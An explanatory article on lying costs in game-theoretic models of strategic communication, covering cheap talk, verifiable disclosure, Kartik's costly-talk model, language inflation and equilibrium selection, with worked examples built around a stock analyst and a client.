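# Lying costs in economic models of strategic communication

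## What is a lying cost, and what happens to communication without one?

Economists call communication strategic when someone who knows more passes information to someone who must act on it, and the two want different things. For example, sellers describe goods to buyers, managers report earnings to shareholders, and taxpayers declare their income. An AI system that describes its own aims to the people who decide how to use it is in a similar position. The informed party may gain from a false report, and the other party knows it. A *lying cost* is any loss that the informed party bears because the literal content of a message is false, such as a fine, a week of work forging accounts, or discomfort at saying something untrue.

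Economists worked out the extreme cases first. In models of *verifiable disclosure*, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published in 1981, the informed party can withhold facts but cannot misstate them, as though lying were infinitely costly. In models of *cheap talk*, messages cost nothing to send, whether true or false, and nobody can check them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel 1982) gives the standard version. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008) models the cases in between, because people do misreport but usually incur some cost when they do. When the conflict of interest is large, all the information gets through in the disclosure models and none does in the cheap-talk models. How much gets through when lying is only mildly costly is therefore an important question, and the natural baseline for answering it is costless lying.

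### An analyst and a client

One of Kartik's examples is a stock analyst whose firm also underwrites the company she rates, earning fees for selling the company's shares to investors. A client reads the rating to learn how good the stock is, but the firm wants the client to buy somewhat more of it than a well-informed client would.

The analyst is the *sender* and the client is the *receiver*. The sender privately knows the *type*, t, which here is the quality of the stock on a scale from 0 to 1. The client reads the message and chooses an action a, such as the share of savings to put into the stock. The client's best choice is a = t, but the analyst would like a = t + b. The *bias*, b, is how far the sender's preferred action lies above the receiver's, and it measures their conflict of interest. In the version that most applied work uses, every value of t is equally likely beforehand, and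 each party loses the square of the distance between the action chosen and the one it wanted, so the receiver's payoff is −(a − t)² and the sender's is −(a − t − b)².

An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which the sender chooses her best report given how the client will interpret it, and the client interprets it correctly given how she reports. Sender types *separate* when each sends its own message, so that the client can identify it, and *pool* when they send the same message. The definition assumes that the client fully understands the situation, including b, and discounts reports accordingly. The client may still not learn everything the sender knows, but in equilibrium he is not systematically wrong.

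### Why free messages lose their detail

If the client believed every rating, an analyst with a stock of quality 0.5 and a bias of 0.1 would report 0.6. The client would then choose a = 0.6, which is exactly the outcome the analyst wanted. The same problem arises with any code that gives each type its own message, because type 0.5 would gain by sending type 0.6's message, and nearly every other type has the same incentive to exaggerate. Full revelation therefore cannot be an equilibrium.

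The argument needs a fine scale. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, gives an example with only four types: 0, ¼, ½ and ¾. With a bias of b = 3/16, the lowest type gains by posing as ¼, because its loss falls from (3/16)² to (1/16)². If the bias is below 1/8, however, all four types can tell the truth in equilibrium, because even the smallest possible exaggeration, ¼, would leave the sender further from her preferred outcome than the truth would.

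On a continuous scale the analyst can always find a way to exaggerate, but she can still communicate coarser information. Take any two actions, one low and one high, that different messages bring about. The analyst prefers whichever is closer to t + b, so one type at the boundary is indifferent between them, every lower type prefers the low action, and every higher type prefers the high one. The types behind each action therefore form an unbroken interval, and the client learns only which interval contains t. The low action is an average of types below the boundary and the high action is an average of types above it, but both must be equally far from a point b above the boundary. The two actions are therefore at least 2b apart, so only finitely many such actions fit between 0 and 1.

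The lengths of the intervals follow from the same indifference. Let x, y and z be three neighbouring cut points. A client who knows only that t lies between x and y chooses the midpoint, (x + y)/2, and for the next interval up chooses (y + z)/2. Type y wants the action y + b, so y + b must lie halfway between those midpoints:

y + b = (x + 2y + z)/4, which rearranges to z − y = (y − x) + 4b.

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. Messages therefore get vaguer towards the top of the scale, which makes sense because the client has reason to doubt high claims. The lengths must add up to 1, so if there are N intervals and the lowest has length L, then NL + 2N(N − 1)b = 1. L is positive only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, which limits the number of intervals.

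With b = 0.1, two intervals fit and three do not. Their lengths are 0.3 and 0.7. The analyst in effect says "low" when t is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise, and the client responds with 0.15 or 0.65. At t = 0.3 she wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either. It is a crude system, and still a useful one. The variance of t is 1/12, or about 0.083, before the client reads anything, and on average about 0.031 afterwards. Two words have removed 63% of it. The same arithmetic for other biases gives:

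| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Their lengths, from the bottom up | Prior variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | from 0.02 to 0.26 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.33, 0.53 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30, 0.70 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10, 0.90 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1.00 | 0% |

The last row gives the threshold that matters most for what follows, and the lowest type, an analyst with a worthless stock, shows where it comes from. At b = ¼, this analyst wants the action ¼. The client chooses 0 after learning the truth and ½ after learning nothing, and both are ¼ away from what the analyst wants. For any larger bias, even the lowest type would rather leave the client with the average than admit what it is, so no type is willing to send a "low" message and a "high" one means nothing. Communication ends well before the conflict is total, since at b = ¼ the lowest type wants only a modest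 overestimate and has no wish to pass for the best.

The analyst loses by this too. As Wolitzky shows, the client's expected loss equals the variance that remains after the message, and the analyst's equals the same variance plus b². At b = 0.1, the analyst expects to lose about 0.041, whereas she would lose 0.01 if she were unable to lie. Before she learns t, she would therefore accept a device that forced her to tell the truth, but when lying is costless she has no way to commit herself to doing so.

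Crawford and Sobel proved the interval result for a much wider class of preferences than squared distances. They also showed that, under some further assumptions, the receiver does better in the best equilibrium as the two parties' preferences come closer. Their existence proof contained errors, but the theorem holds, and Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected the proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*.

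The table lists the most informative equilibrium, but there are always others. In a *babbling* equilibrium, the client ignores every rating, so the analyst has no reason to make ratings informative. Crawford and Sobel argued informally for the most informative equilibrium, which both parties prefer when losses are squared. Wolitzky also presents a later argument by Ying Chen, Navin Kartik and Joel Sobel. A sender who is known to exaggerate upwards should be able to confess credibly to being the lowest type, so an equilibrium in which type 0 would like to confess looks unstable. At b = 0.1, babbling gives type 0 the action 0.5 when it wants 0.1, so it would much rather confess and get 0. In the two-interval equilibrium it gets 0.15, which it prefers to confessing. One way to justify this criterion is to add lying costs and let them shrink towards zero, so even a vanishing cost may help determine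 which equilibrium people play.

Cheap talk models don't determine which words the analyst uses. Only the client's interpretation matters, so the messages could be names of football teams, as Dean (2017) remarks in *Cheap Talk*. For a stock with t below 0.3, the analyst might say "t is between 0 and 0.3", which is true. She might instead say "t is 0.9" for every such stock and "t is 1" for the rest, which is nearly always false. A client who knows the code learns the same thing either way, so a theory of lying needs something that ties words to facts.

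### What happens when lying is impossible

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analyses a salesman who has data about his product. He can conceal the data or report it, precisely or vaguely, but he cannot misreport it, perhaps because a demonstration would expose him or because the law punishes false advertising. In equilibrium he reveals all the data, including the bad results. The argument for this is called *unraveling*.

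Suppose an auditor has scored the analyst's stock from 1 to 5, with every score equally likely, and given her a certificate of the score. She can show the certificate to the client or withhold it, and she wants the client to think as well of the stock as possible. The client knows she has the certificate.

If every analyst stayed silent, the client would assume the average score, 3. Analysts with a 4 or a 5 therefore do better by showing their certificates. Only analysts with a 1, 2 or 3 then stay silent, so the client assumes a silent analyst has the average of those scores, 2. This gives analysts with a 3 a reason to show their certificates as well. The average among silent analysts then falls to 1.5, so analysts with a 2 also show theirs. In the end, the client correctly assumes that any silent analyst has a 1.

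Milgrom's general proof is shorter than the step-by-step argument. The salesman can always prove exactly what he knows, so in equilibrium he never sends a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than the facts warrant. But a buyer who reads reports correctly cannot be too optimistic on average, so the buyer's estimate must be right every time. A footnote in the paper credits Grossman with essentially the same argument.

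The size of the conflict of interest no longer matters. An analyst who always wants the client to buy as much as possible could convey nothing by cheap talk, but here she reveals everything because the client is extremely suspicious of anything she leaves out. That suspicion rests on an assumption that Milgrom himself called extreme, which is that the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." If the client cannot tell whether a certificate exists, an analyst with a bad score can stay silent and be mistaken for one who has nothing to show. Milgrom also examined a buyer who can take in only a limited number of the salesman's data. The salesman then truthfully reports the most favourable ones, up to the limit.

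### Lies and deception

Between the extremes of free lying and impossible lying, the analyst can lie but incurs a cost when she does. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel 2019) defines a lie by what a message means, separately from its effect on the listener. Some messages have an accepted meaning of the form "the type is in this set". Such a message is a *lie* if the sender believes the type is outside the set. It is true if she believes the type is in the set, and it is the *whole truth* if the set contains only that type. An analyst who writes "t is 0.9" about a stock she believes has quality 0.5 has therefore lied even if no client believes her.

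*Deception* depends on what the listener comes to believe. Roughly, a message deceives if the sender had another message available that would have left the receiver's beliefs closer to the truth. (In the formal version, the belief after the deceptive message is a mixture of the belief after the better message and some belief that gives the true state no chance at all.)

Lying and deception can easily occur without each other. A seller who inflates every claim, to buyers who discount every claim by the right amount, lies constantly but deceives nobody. Sobel notes that this is sometimes called "puffery". An analyst who hides a poor certificate from a client who cannot tell whether she has one deceives without lying. Deception can also occur in equilibrium, even though the receiver's beliefs are correct on average. Suppose half of all stocks are good, and the analyst calls every good stock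 "good" but also calls bad stocks "good" half the time and "bad" the other half. A client who hears "good" correctly believes that the stock is good with probability two thirds. But when the stock is bad, calling it "good" is both a lie and a deception, because "bad" would have told the client the truth.

Philosophers often include an intention to deceive in the definition of lying. Sobel leaves it out, and cites a study by Linda Coleman and Paul Kay in which people judging short stories decided whether a statement was a lie mainly by whether the speaker believed it to be false. This definition is practical for economists because a lying cost then depends on the sender's type and the literal content of her message, so they can compute it without knowing how the receiver will interpret the message. A sender who minds giving the receiver a false belief, rather than saying something false, bears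 a *deception cost*, which has different consequences.

Kartik's model adds a lying cost to the game of Crawford and Sobel. The message m has the literal meaning "my type is m", and a sender of type t who claims to be m has a lying cost of, for example, k(m − t)², where k is the *cost intensity*. At k = 0 the game is cheap talk again, and as k grows without limit, reports approach the literal truth. For values in between, senders mostly exaggerate and receivers discount their messages.

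### When a cost makes a message informative

Expense alone does not make a message credible. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows that the cost must also be lower for the people the message truthfully describes. In its model, employers can observe applicants' education but not their productivity. Suppose some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others 2, and that y units of education cost the less productive group y and the more productive group only y/2, counting effort and unpleasantness as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else, so acquiring y* units raises the wage by 1. The less productive group declines to do so if y* is above 1, and the more productive group does so if y*/2 is below 1. Any y* between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly, even though education teaches them nothing in this example.

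If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from it. The cost has to be higher for the type that wants to pass for another, and high enough to deter it. At y* = 0.5, the costs still differ between the groups, but everyone finds the education worthwhile, so the employer can't use it to tell them apart.

A lying cost automatically meets Spence's condition that a signal's cost differ across types. The sentence "my type is 0.9" is free for type 0.9 and costly for type 0.5. A fee on every rating, true or false, would be the same for both types. Spence's condition depends on his setting, where all applicants want the higher wage equally. In Crawford and Sobel's game, the types want different actions, so the sender can convey some information even when messages are costless. Kartik cites a result by David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey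 Banks that a sender in this game can even reveal her type fully by publicly burning money, provided she can burn enough, although burning a given amount costs every type the same. Lying costs do not require the sender to burn money, but Spence's condition alone does not determine whether a small lying cost is large enough to matter.

### Where lying costs come from

Kartik lists several sources of lying costs. One is the penalty for a lie that is caught. Tax authorities, for example, audit a random sample of returns and fine taxpayers who understated their income. The expected cost of the lie is then the chance of an audit times the fine. If the chance is fixed and the fine rises faster than the size of the misstatement, the cost has the shape Kartik's model assumes. If the fine is instead the same for every lie, large or small, the sender faces a *fixed lying cost*, c.

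Another source of lying costs is the effort of falsifying a report. A manager who wants to overstate profits has to spend time and resources falsifying the accounts, and a larger overstatement takes more work. This cost arises even if nobody checks the report, but only when the report needs supporting material, because a false sentence on its own takes no more effort to write than a true one.

The remaining source of lying costs is *lying aversion*, a person's willingness to give up money to avoid stating something false. Kartik could already cite several experiments on it. It applies to a statement alone, without an auditor or paperwork.

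Kartik adds a case that behaves like a lying cost although lying itself carries no penalty. Suppose that with probability q the client is credulous and takes ratings literally. A wildly inflated rating would then lead a credulous client to buy even more than the analyst wants, and this risk restrains her. Mathematically, the effect is the same as a lying cost with intensity k = q/(1 − q), so a one-in-ten chance of a credulous client corresponds to k of about 0.11. However, the restraint pulls her towards the rating she would most like a credulous client to read, which is t + b, or the top of the scale if that is lower, rather than towards the truth.

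The source of a lying cost matters to the receiver as much as its size. How well a penalty deters lying depends on whether someone keeps checking, and falsifying takes less effort as forgery gets easier. The sender's own aversion to lying may remain when both the penalty and the effort are gone, but the receiver cannot see it.

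## Why does a cost of lying produce exaggeration instead of truth?

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, added a cost of misreporting to Crawford and Sobel's game and removed the upper limit on what the sender can claim. They found that the sender can then reveal everything she knows, however small the cost, but she does so by overstating, and she overstates more when the cost is smaller.

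To fit the analyst to this setting, let t be a company's profit next year in dollars per share, which can be any number, positive or negative. The client acts on a figure a. As before, he wants a = t and the analyst wants a = t + b. She states a forecast m and bears a cost of k(m − t)² if it differs from the truth, so her payoff is

−(a − t − b)² − k(m − t)².

### Why plain truth unravels

Suppose the client took every forecast literally. If the analyst told the truth, the client's action would fall b short of the one the analyst wants. Overstating by a small amount ε would gain her roughly 2bε and cost her kε². For a small enough ε, the gain is larger than the cost, whatever k is. With b = 0.5 and k = 1, for example, overstating by one cent gains her about 0.01 and costs her 0.0001.

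She would stop at an overstatement of b/(1 + k), which is 0.25 here. But a client who knows this subtracts 0.25 from every forecast, so she has a reason to add 0.375. If he subtracts 0.375, she adds 0.4375. The process settles when she adds 0.5 and he subtracts 0.5.

Exaggeration starts only because very small lies cost almost nothing. Suppose instead that every lie has the same fixed cost c. If the client takes forecasts literally, the most the analyst can gain by lying is b², so she tells the truth whenever c is at least b², or 0.25 in this example. Exaggeration is therefore the expected result when a fine rises with the size of the misstatement, or when accounts take more work to falsify the further they stray from the truth. It is a less obvious prediction for someone who minds saying anything false at all.

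### The equilibrium

Suppose the analyst adds the same amount s to every forecast and the client subtracts s. If she states m, he acts on m − s, and her payoff is −(m − s − t − b)² − k(m − t)². At her best choice of m, the derivative of this is zero:

(m − s − t − b) + k(m − t) = 0.

In equilibrium the client's deduction must be right, so m = t + s. Substituting this gives ks = b, or s = b/k. Every type therefore claims t + b/k. The sender's payoff is a downward-opening parabola in m, so this claim maximizes it. The client subtracts b/k and learns t exactly. This is *language inflation*, in which the sender claims a higher type than the true one and the receiver expects and discounts the exaggeration.

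If the overstatement can vary with the type, so that type t claims m(t), the condition becomes

k(m(t) − t) · m′(t) = b.

Here m′(t) is how much the analyst has to raise her claim to pass for a type one unit higher. Under the condition, the extra lying cost of passing for a slightly higher type equals the gain. If the scale has no top or bottom, other rising schedules also satisfy the condition, but in all of them every type overstates by more than b/k.

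An analyst does worse by telling the truth, because the client subtracts b/k from an honest forecast too. If the profit is 2, with b = 0.5 and k = 1, in equilibrium she says 2.5 and the client acts on 2. She loses 0.25 because the action is lower than she wants and another 0.25 in lying costs. If she says 2, the client acts on 1.5, a dollar below what she wants, and she loses 1. She also does worse if she overstates by slightly more or less than 0.5. At 0.4 or 0.6, she loses 0.52 in total, compared with 0.50 in equilibrium.

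*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein 1989) had already shown that managers can face the same problem. In the model, managers raise this year's earnings by giving up investments that would have paid more later. Investors cannot see how much managers have given up, but they expect some inflation of earnings and deduct the right amount, so the firm loses good investments without fooling anyone. Managers would do better if none of them inflated earnings and investors deducted nothing, but then every manager would have a reason to inflate. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves both worse off than cooperation would.

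### A scale with a bottom

Some quantities have a natural floor. Kartik and colleagues mention an estate agent who forecasts the price of a property, which cannot fall below zero. The lowest type, t = 0, has no reason to pay for an exaggeration that only identifies it as the lowest type, so it tells the truth. (Other equilibria exist in which even this type exaggerates, but economists usually set them aside as needlessly expensive.) Types just above zero have to overstate by enough to stop lower types from copying them. The overstatement v climbs steeply at first and then levels off, approaching b/k without reaching it:

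t = −v − (b/k) · ln(1 − kv/b).

With b = 0.5 and k = 1, type 0.1 overstates by about 0.25 and type 0.7 by about 0.45, so across most of the scale, the overstatement is close to what it would be without a floor.

The existence of a lowest type matters more for the sender's lying cost. That cost is zero for the lowest type, t = 0, and rises by less than 2b for each unit of t, because 2b is the rate at which she gains from being taken for a higher type. Type t's lying cost therefore never exceeds 2bt, even if k is tiny.

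### What happens when lying becomes cheap

With b = 0.5, the results for three values of k are:

| Cost intensity k | Overstatement, no floor | Lying cost, no floor | Overstatement of type 1, floor at 0 | Lying cost of type 1, floor at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.64 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 25 | 9.3 | 0.87 |

The client learns t exactly in every row. The cost of exaggerating slightly more keeps types apart, and without a floor this is 2k times b/k, or 2b, whatever k is. If k falls to a tenth of its value, the analyst's lie becomes ten times as large. Her total cost is k times the square of the lie, so it also rises tenfold. This total is b²/k, which grows without limit as k shrinks.

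With a floor, type 1's cost instead levels off at 2b, which is 1 here. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) finds the same divide in a related model, where the sender bears a cost for departing from a private reference point such as her own valuation model. As that cost becomes small, reports reveal almost everything. The sender's expected cost stays finite if types are bounded, but becomes infinite if types have no lower bound and the conflict of interest does not fade as types fall.

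The result jumps at exactly k = 0, where the equilibrium condition would require b to be zero. No schedule satisfies that condition, so the game is cheap talk again. Kartik and colleagues note that even without limits on the scale, a client facing an analyst with a constant bias still learns only which interval contains t. The jump occurs because the analyst's claims grow without bound as k shrinks, instead of converging to a cheap-talk code. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, find a similar jump when the sender also incurs a cost for misleading the receiver.

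A very small lying cost can support full revelation only if the analyst can make claims of any size and the cost keeps rising with the lie. If there is a highest possible claim, the top types run out of room to exaggerate. If the law capped the fine, even the steepest part of the penalty would be too weak to offset the gain from exaggerating when k is low enough. Even when both conditions hold, Kartik and colleagues do not rule out equilibria without full revelation. They report that interval equilibria like Crawford and Sobel's can survive when the cost comes from credulous receivers and there are few enough of them. They find these equilibria unsatisfying because they depend on somewhat implausible readings of claims that no sender makes in equilibrium. Still, the sender may prefer an equilibrium with some pooling because her lying costs are lower.

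### Would the sender still take part?

In the model, the analyst has to issue a forecast. Suppose instead that she could decide, before learning t, never to issue forecasts, and that a client without a forecast acts on the average profit. Her expected loss from silence is the variance of t plus b², and her loss from reporting is b² + b²/k, so she prefers to report only if b²/k is smaller than the variance. With a variance of 1 and b = 0.5, k has to be above 0.25, so she would report at k = 1 and stay silent at 0.1 or 0.01. Bertomeu and Cheynel likewise expect that a sender facing unlimited costs "would likely refuse to communicate if given an exit option." A very low penalty for lying could then lead to no communication at all, even though the equilibrium with compulsory reports is fully informative.

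A sender who decides whether to speak after learning t is in a different position, because the receiver can draw conclusions from her silence. Einhorn and Ziv (2010), in *Biased Voluntary Disclosure*, study a manager who wants as high a share price as possible. Investors are unsure whether she has any information. If she does, she can stay silent or pay a fixed cost to issue a report, and misreporting costs her more the further the report strays from the truth. She reports only if her news is good enough, and the option to misreport does not change how good it must be.

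The reason is the same as for a scale with a lowest point. The manager with the weakest news worth reporting does not need to distinguish herself from anyone reporting worse news, so she can report truthfully and weigh only the fixed cost against silence. Managers with better news exaggerate, and for very good news the exaggeration approaches the level it would reach if reporting were compulsory. The option to stay silent therefore creates a lowest reporter even when the scale has no lowest point. Managers with better news than hers never exaggerate so much that the cost exceeds what they gain by reporting, since they could stay silent instead.

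### Clients who believe everything

Kartik and colleagues had credulous clients in mind from the start. They cite evidence that analysts' recommendations are too optimistic and that investors differ in how they respond to them.

Even when lying has no direct cost, a chance q that the client is credulous acts like a lying cost with k = q/(1 − q), centred on t + b instead of on the truth. The analyst therefore adds b/k on top of b, for a total overstatement of b/q. With b = 0.5 and q = 0.1, she overstates by 5. A sophisticated client expects this, subtracts 5 and learns the truth, so in Sobel's terms she lies to him but doesn't deceive him. She does deceive a credulous client, who acts on t + 5, which is 4.5 more than even she wanted. She doesn't exaggerate more because that would push him still further past the action she wants.

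The expected harm from credulity grows as credulous clients become rarer. When q falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the analyst overstates by 50, and a credulous client's loss, measured as a squared error, rises from 25 to 2,500. Such clients are a tenth as common but each loses a hundred times as much, so the expected harm grows tenfold. The analyst's own expected loss, b²(1/q − 1), also rises, from 2.25 to 24.75. She exaggerates even if no client is credulous, as long as she believes hers might be.

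The sender's losses disappear if she addresses a whole market and cares only about its average response. When a share q of investors is credulous, she still overstates the truth, t, by b/q. Sophisticated investors act on t and credulous ones on t + b/q, so the average response is t + b, which is exactly what she wanted. This holds for any positive q, however small.

Kartik and colleagues use this case to explain why regulators might force financial firms to separate research from investment banking. In Crawford and Sobel's game, the bias destroys information without misleading anyone on average, so a firm should want to remove it voluntarily. A firm that can move the market through its credulous investors has less reason to remove the bias. Compulsory separation would then protect those investors and leave sophisticated ones, who already see through the exaggeration, no worse off.

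## How much gets through when there is a highest possible claim?

Most rating scales have a highest rating, so an analyst cannot exaggerate without limit, as she can on an open-ended scale. In Kartik's model, the type and the claim are both numbers between 0 and 1, and the client can never identify every type, however high the lying cost. In the equilibria Kartik studies, analysts with poor stocks exaggerate, but the client can infer each type from the rating, while analysts with good stocks all give the highest rating. If the conflict of interest is large and the lying cost is low, every analyst gives the highest rating and the client learns nothing.

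### Why the claims run out

Suppose again that every quality t between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and let r be the quality the analyst claims. Her payoff is −(a − t − b)² − k(r − t)². At k = 1, a lie of a given size costs her as much as an action that misses her target by the same distance. For the client to tell neighbouring types apart, r has to rise with t at the rate

r′(t) = b / (k(r − t)),

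which is the same condition as on an open-ended scale. While the overstatement r − t is below b/k, this rate is above 1, so the claim climbs faster than the truth and the overstatement grows. An overstatement that started above b/k would shrink towards b/k without reaching it. Either way, it never comes back to zero. But an analyst with the best possible stock, t = 1, has no room to overstate, so no such schedule can cover the whole scale.

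As on any scale with a floor, the cheapest schedule starts with the truth, r = 0 at t = 0. The condition then has a single solution, which Kartik calls the separating function:

exp(−(k/b)r) = 1 − (k/b)(r − t).

This is the same curve as for a scale with a floor and no ceiling, except that it stops at r = 1, which it reaches at t = 1 − (b/k)(1 − exp(−k/b)). With b = 0.5 and k = 1, t is about 0.57, so the analysts with the best 43% of stocks would have no higher claim left to make.

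### Who gives the top rating

The pool of analysts who claim 1 begins below 0.57. An analyst with a stock of exactly 0.57 would have to claim 1 to set herself apart from analysts with worse stocks. If analysts with better stocks also claim 1, her lying cost is the same, but the client acts on an average that includes their stocks. She therefore prefers to pool with them, and so do some analysts with slightly worse stocks.

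The cutoff type, t\*, is indifferent between the two. If she makes her own claim, r\*, the client acts on t\*, which is b below what she wants. If she gives the top rating, the client acts on the midpoint of the pool, (1 + t\*)/2, but her lie is larger. At the cutoff, the gain from the better action equals the extra lying cost:

b² − ((1 − t\*)/2 − b)² = k[(1 − t\*)² − (r\* − t\*)²].

With b = 0.5 and k = 1, the cutoff type is 0.39, and an analyst of that type would claim 0.79 if she didn't give the top rating. If she claims 0.79, she loses 0.25 because of the low action and about 0.16 in lying costs. If she gives the top rating, she loses only about 0.04 because of the action but about 0.37 in lying costs, so her total loss is 0.41 either way. An analyst with a worse stock would lose more by giving the top rating than by making her own claim, and an analyst with a better stock would lose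 less. No analyst makes a claim between 0.79 and 1.

### What the client learns when the conflict is large

At b = 0.5, cheap talk conveys nothing. To see when a lying cost changes this, suppose that every analyst gives the top rating and the client chooses an action of 0.5, the average value. The analyst with the most reason to deviate is the one whose stock is worth 0. She wants an action of 0.5 and gets it, but lying costs her k. If she told the truth, she would avoid that cost, but the client would choose 0 and she would lose b², or 0.25. She therefore keeps giving the top rating as long as k is at most 0.25.

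For other biases of at least ¼, the same comparison gives a threshold of k = b − ¼. Kartik proves that all the equilibria in the class he studies are uninformative up to this threshold and informative above it. At b = 1, where even the analyst with a worthless stock wants the highest action, k has to exceed 0.75 for these equilibria to be informative.

Solving the cutoff condition numerically for b = 0.5 gives:

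| Cost intensity k | Types the client identifies | Highest claim below the top | Client's action after the top rating | Prior variance removed | Analyst's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | none | 0.50 | 0% | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0% | none | 0.50 | 0% | 0.42 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.35 | 0.52 | 10% | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 0.63 | 0.58 | 41% | 0.41 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 78% | 0.38 |
| 5 | 84% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 99.6% | 0.29 |

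The variance figures depend only on the share of types in the pool, p = 1 − t\*. The client makes no error about the types he identifies. Quality in the pool is spread evenly over an interval of length p, so its variance is p²/12. Since a share p of stocks falls in the pool, the average remaining variance is p³/12, compared with 1/12 originally. The lying cost therefore removes a share 1 − p³ of the original variance, which is more than the share of types the client identifies, 1 − p. At k = 1, he identifies 39% of stocks and learns that the others are all above 0.39, which together removes 78% of the variance.

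Any rating below the top one reveals the stock's exact value. At k = 0.5, for example, a client who reads a rating of 0.5 can work out that the stock is worth 0.11, because an analyst with a slightly better stock would have claimed slightly more. The top rating is far vaguer. Analysts give it to 84% of stocks, including some worth only 0.17, so the client can only act on their average value, 0.58, and learns little about the stocks he might want to buy. Cheap talk also gets vaguer towards the top, but its intervals widen gradually, whereas here the client loses the exact values all at once at the cutoff.

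Kartik suggests that k is higher for an analyst whose pay and reputation depend more on accurate assessments. If so, the model predicts that among analysts with the same conflict of interest, those whose pay depends more on accuracy will give fewer top ratings and exaggerate less in their other ratings. Researchers could check this against ratings data.

The last column shows that the analyst's expected loss rises from 0.33 to 0.42 as k rises from 0 to 0.25. She incurs a lying cost for lies that give the client no information, and she can't stop because the client would read a lower rating as an admission that the stock is worthless. At k = 2 her expected loss is 0.34, still slightly higher than at k = 0. A strong lying cost helps her because it comes close to the commitment to honesty that she would have accepted before learning t, but a mild one only hurts her. The ceiling prevents any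 lie from being larger than 1, so the lying cost can't exceed k, whereas on an open-ended scale it grows without limit as k shrinks.

### When the conflict is small

The outcome is quite different when the conflict of interest is small, because the words around a rating can convey information that the rating does not. Kartik assumes that the sender can make the same literal claim in many ways. A firm, for example, can attach any explanation to an earnings figure, and only the figure is costly to falsify. Similarly, an analyst might give the top rating on its own or add "with strong conviction".

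With b = 0.1, the most informative cheap-talk equilibrium divides stocks at 0.3 and removes 63% of the variance. This equilibrium survives unchanged for any k up to 0.0075. Every analyst gives the top rating, but those with stocks below 0.3 word it differently from the rest, and the client acts on 0.15 or 0.65. The client learns which interval the stock is in from the free wording and nothing from the rating, which is false for nearly every stock. The limit of 0.0075 again comes from the analyst with a worthless stock. She wants 0.1, so she loses 0.0025 plus k if she gives the top rating and 0.01 if she reports the truth.

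Above that limit, the client can begin to identify the worst stocks. At k = 0.05, there is an equilibrium in which the client identifies every type below about 0.17. The remaining analysts all give the top rating, but those with types below about 0.38 word it differently from those above. This equilibrium removes 75% of the variance. At k = 0.25, there is an equilibrium with only one wording of the top rating, in which the client identifies every type below 0.62. It removes 95% of the variance. With the same k but b = 0.5, the ratings convey nothing. Kartik proves that once some types separate, a higher k makes equilibria with a single pool more informative, but he does not prove this for equilibria with several pools.

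The effect of a small lying cost depends almost entirely on the size of the conflict. If cheap talk already conveys information, a small cost preserves that communication and, as it rises a little, improves on it. If cheap talk conveys nothing, a lying cost doesn't help until it exceeds b − ¼.

### How a vanishing cost selects an equilibrium

When k is tiny and b is below ¼, the outcome is close to a cheap-talk equilibrium, but cheap talk has several equilibria, including babbling, in which the client ignores the analyst. Before the analyst learns t, both parties prefer the most informative equilibrium. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, find this a weak reason to select it, because analysts who know their types disagree about which equilibrium is best. For example, at b = 0.1, an analyst with a stock of 0.4 gets exactly the action she wants under babbling.

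Lying costs give a better reason to rule out babbling. Suppose that b = 0.1, that every analyst gives the top rating in the same words, and that the client responds with an action of 0.5. Nobody claims 0.95. If the client would respond to that claim with 0.5 or less, the analyst with a worthless stock would make it, because it is a smaller lie and she wants an action of only 0.1. If he would respond with more than 0.5, an analyst whose stock is worth 0.95 would make it, because it is true and so carries no lying cost. One of them would switch to 0.95 whatever the client's response, so babbling is not an equilibrium for any positive k. If k were zero, the client could treat 0.95 exactly like the top rating, and neither analyst would have a reason to prefer it.

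Chen and colleagues connect this to their *no incentive to separate* criterion, which requires that the lowest type not want to reveal itself. They show that as lying costs shrink to zero, equilibria can converge only to cheap-talk equilibria that meet this criterion, provided that higher types make higher claims and higher claims lead to higher actions. When types are equally likely and losses are quadratic, only the equilibrium with the most intervals meets it.

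Their result requires only that the lying cost grow with the distance between claim and truth. They reach the same selection with two other small changes to the game. One is a slight chance that the sender always tells the truth, combined with a slight chance that the receiver believes everything. The other lets the sender prove that her type is no higher than it really is, which seems harmless because she normally wants to look better. (If she could prove instead that her type is no *lower* than it is, she would end up revealing it, as in Milgrom's model.) They do not know whether vanishing lying costs could select a different equilibrium when claims or actions do not rise in this orderly way.

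Rival criteria do worse in this example. Standard refinements of signalling games eliminate nothing when messages are free, and a proposal by Joseph Farrell eliminates every equilibrium whenever there is more than one. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) supports selecting an informative equilibrium without any lying cost. It restricts both players to strategies in which higher types send higher messages and higher messages lead to higher actions. Under a standard regularity condition, repeatedly deleting dominated strategies then leaves one equilibrium, and players who keep adjusting to each other's last move converge to it.

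The condition of Chen and colleagues narrows the set of equilibria less in other settings. In their example with three types, 0, ½ and 1, and a bias below ¼, it rules out babbling but leaves both full revelation and an equilibrium that pools the top two types. It also requires a type that no other type wants to be mistaken for, and *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) notes that it is unclear how to extend it to cheap-talk games in general. In the stock example, the condition has nothing to select when b is ¼ or more, because babbling is the only cheap-talk outcome and even the lowest type is content with it.

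### How much depends on the shape of the cost

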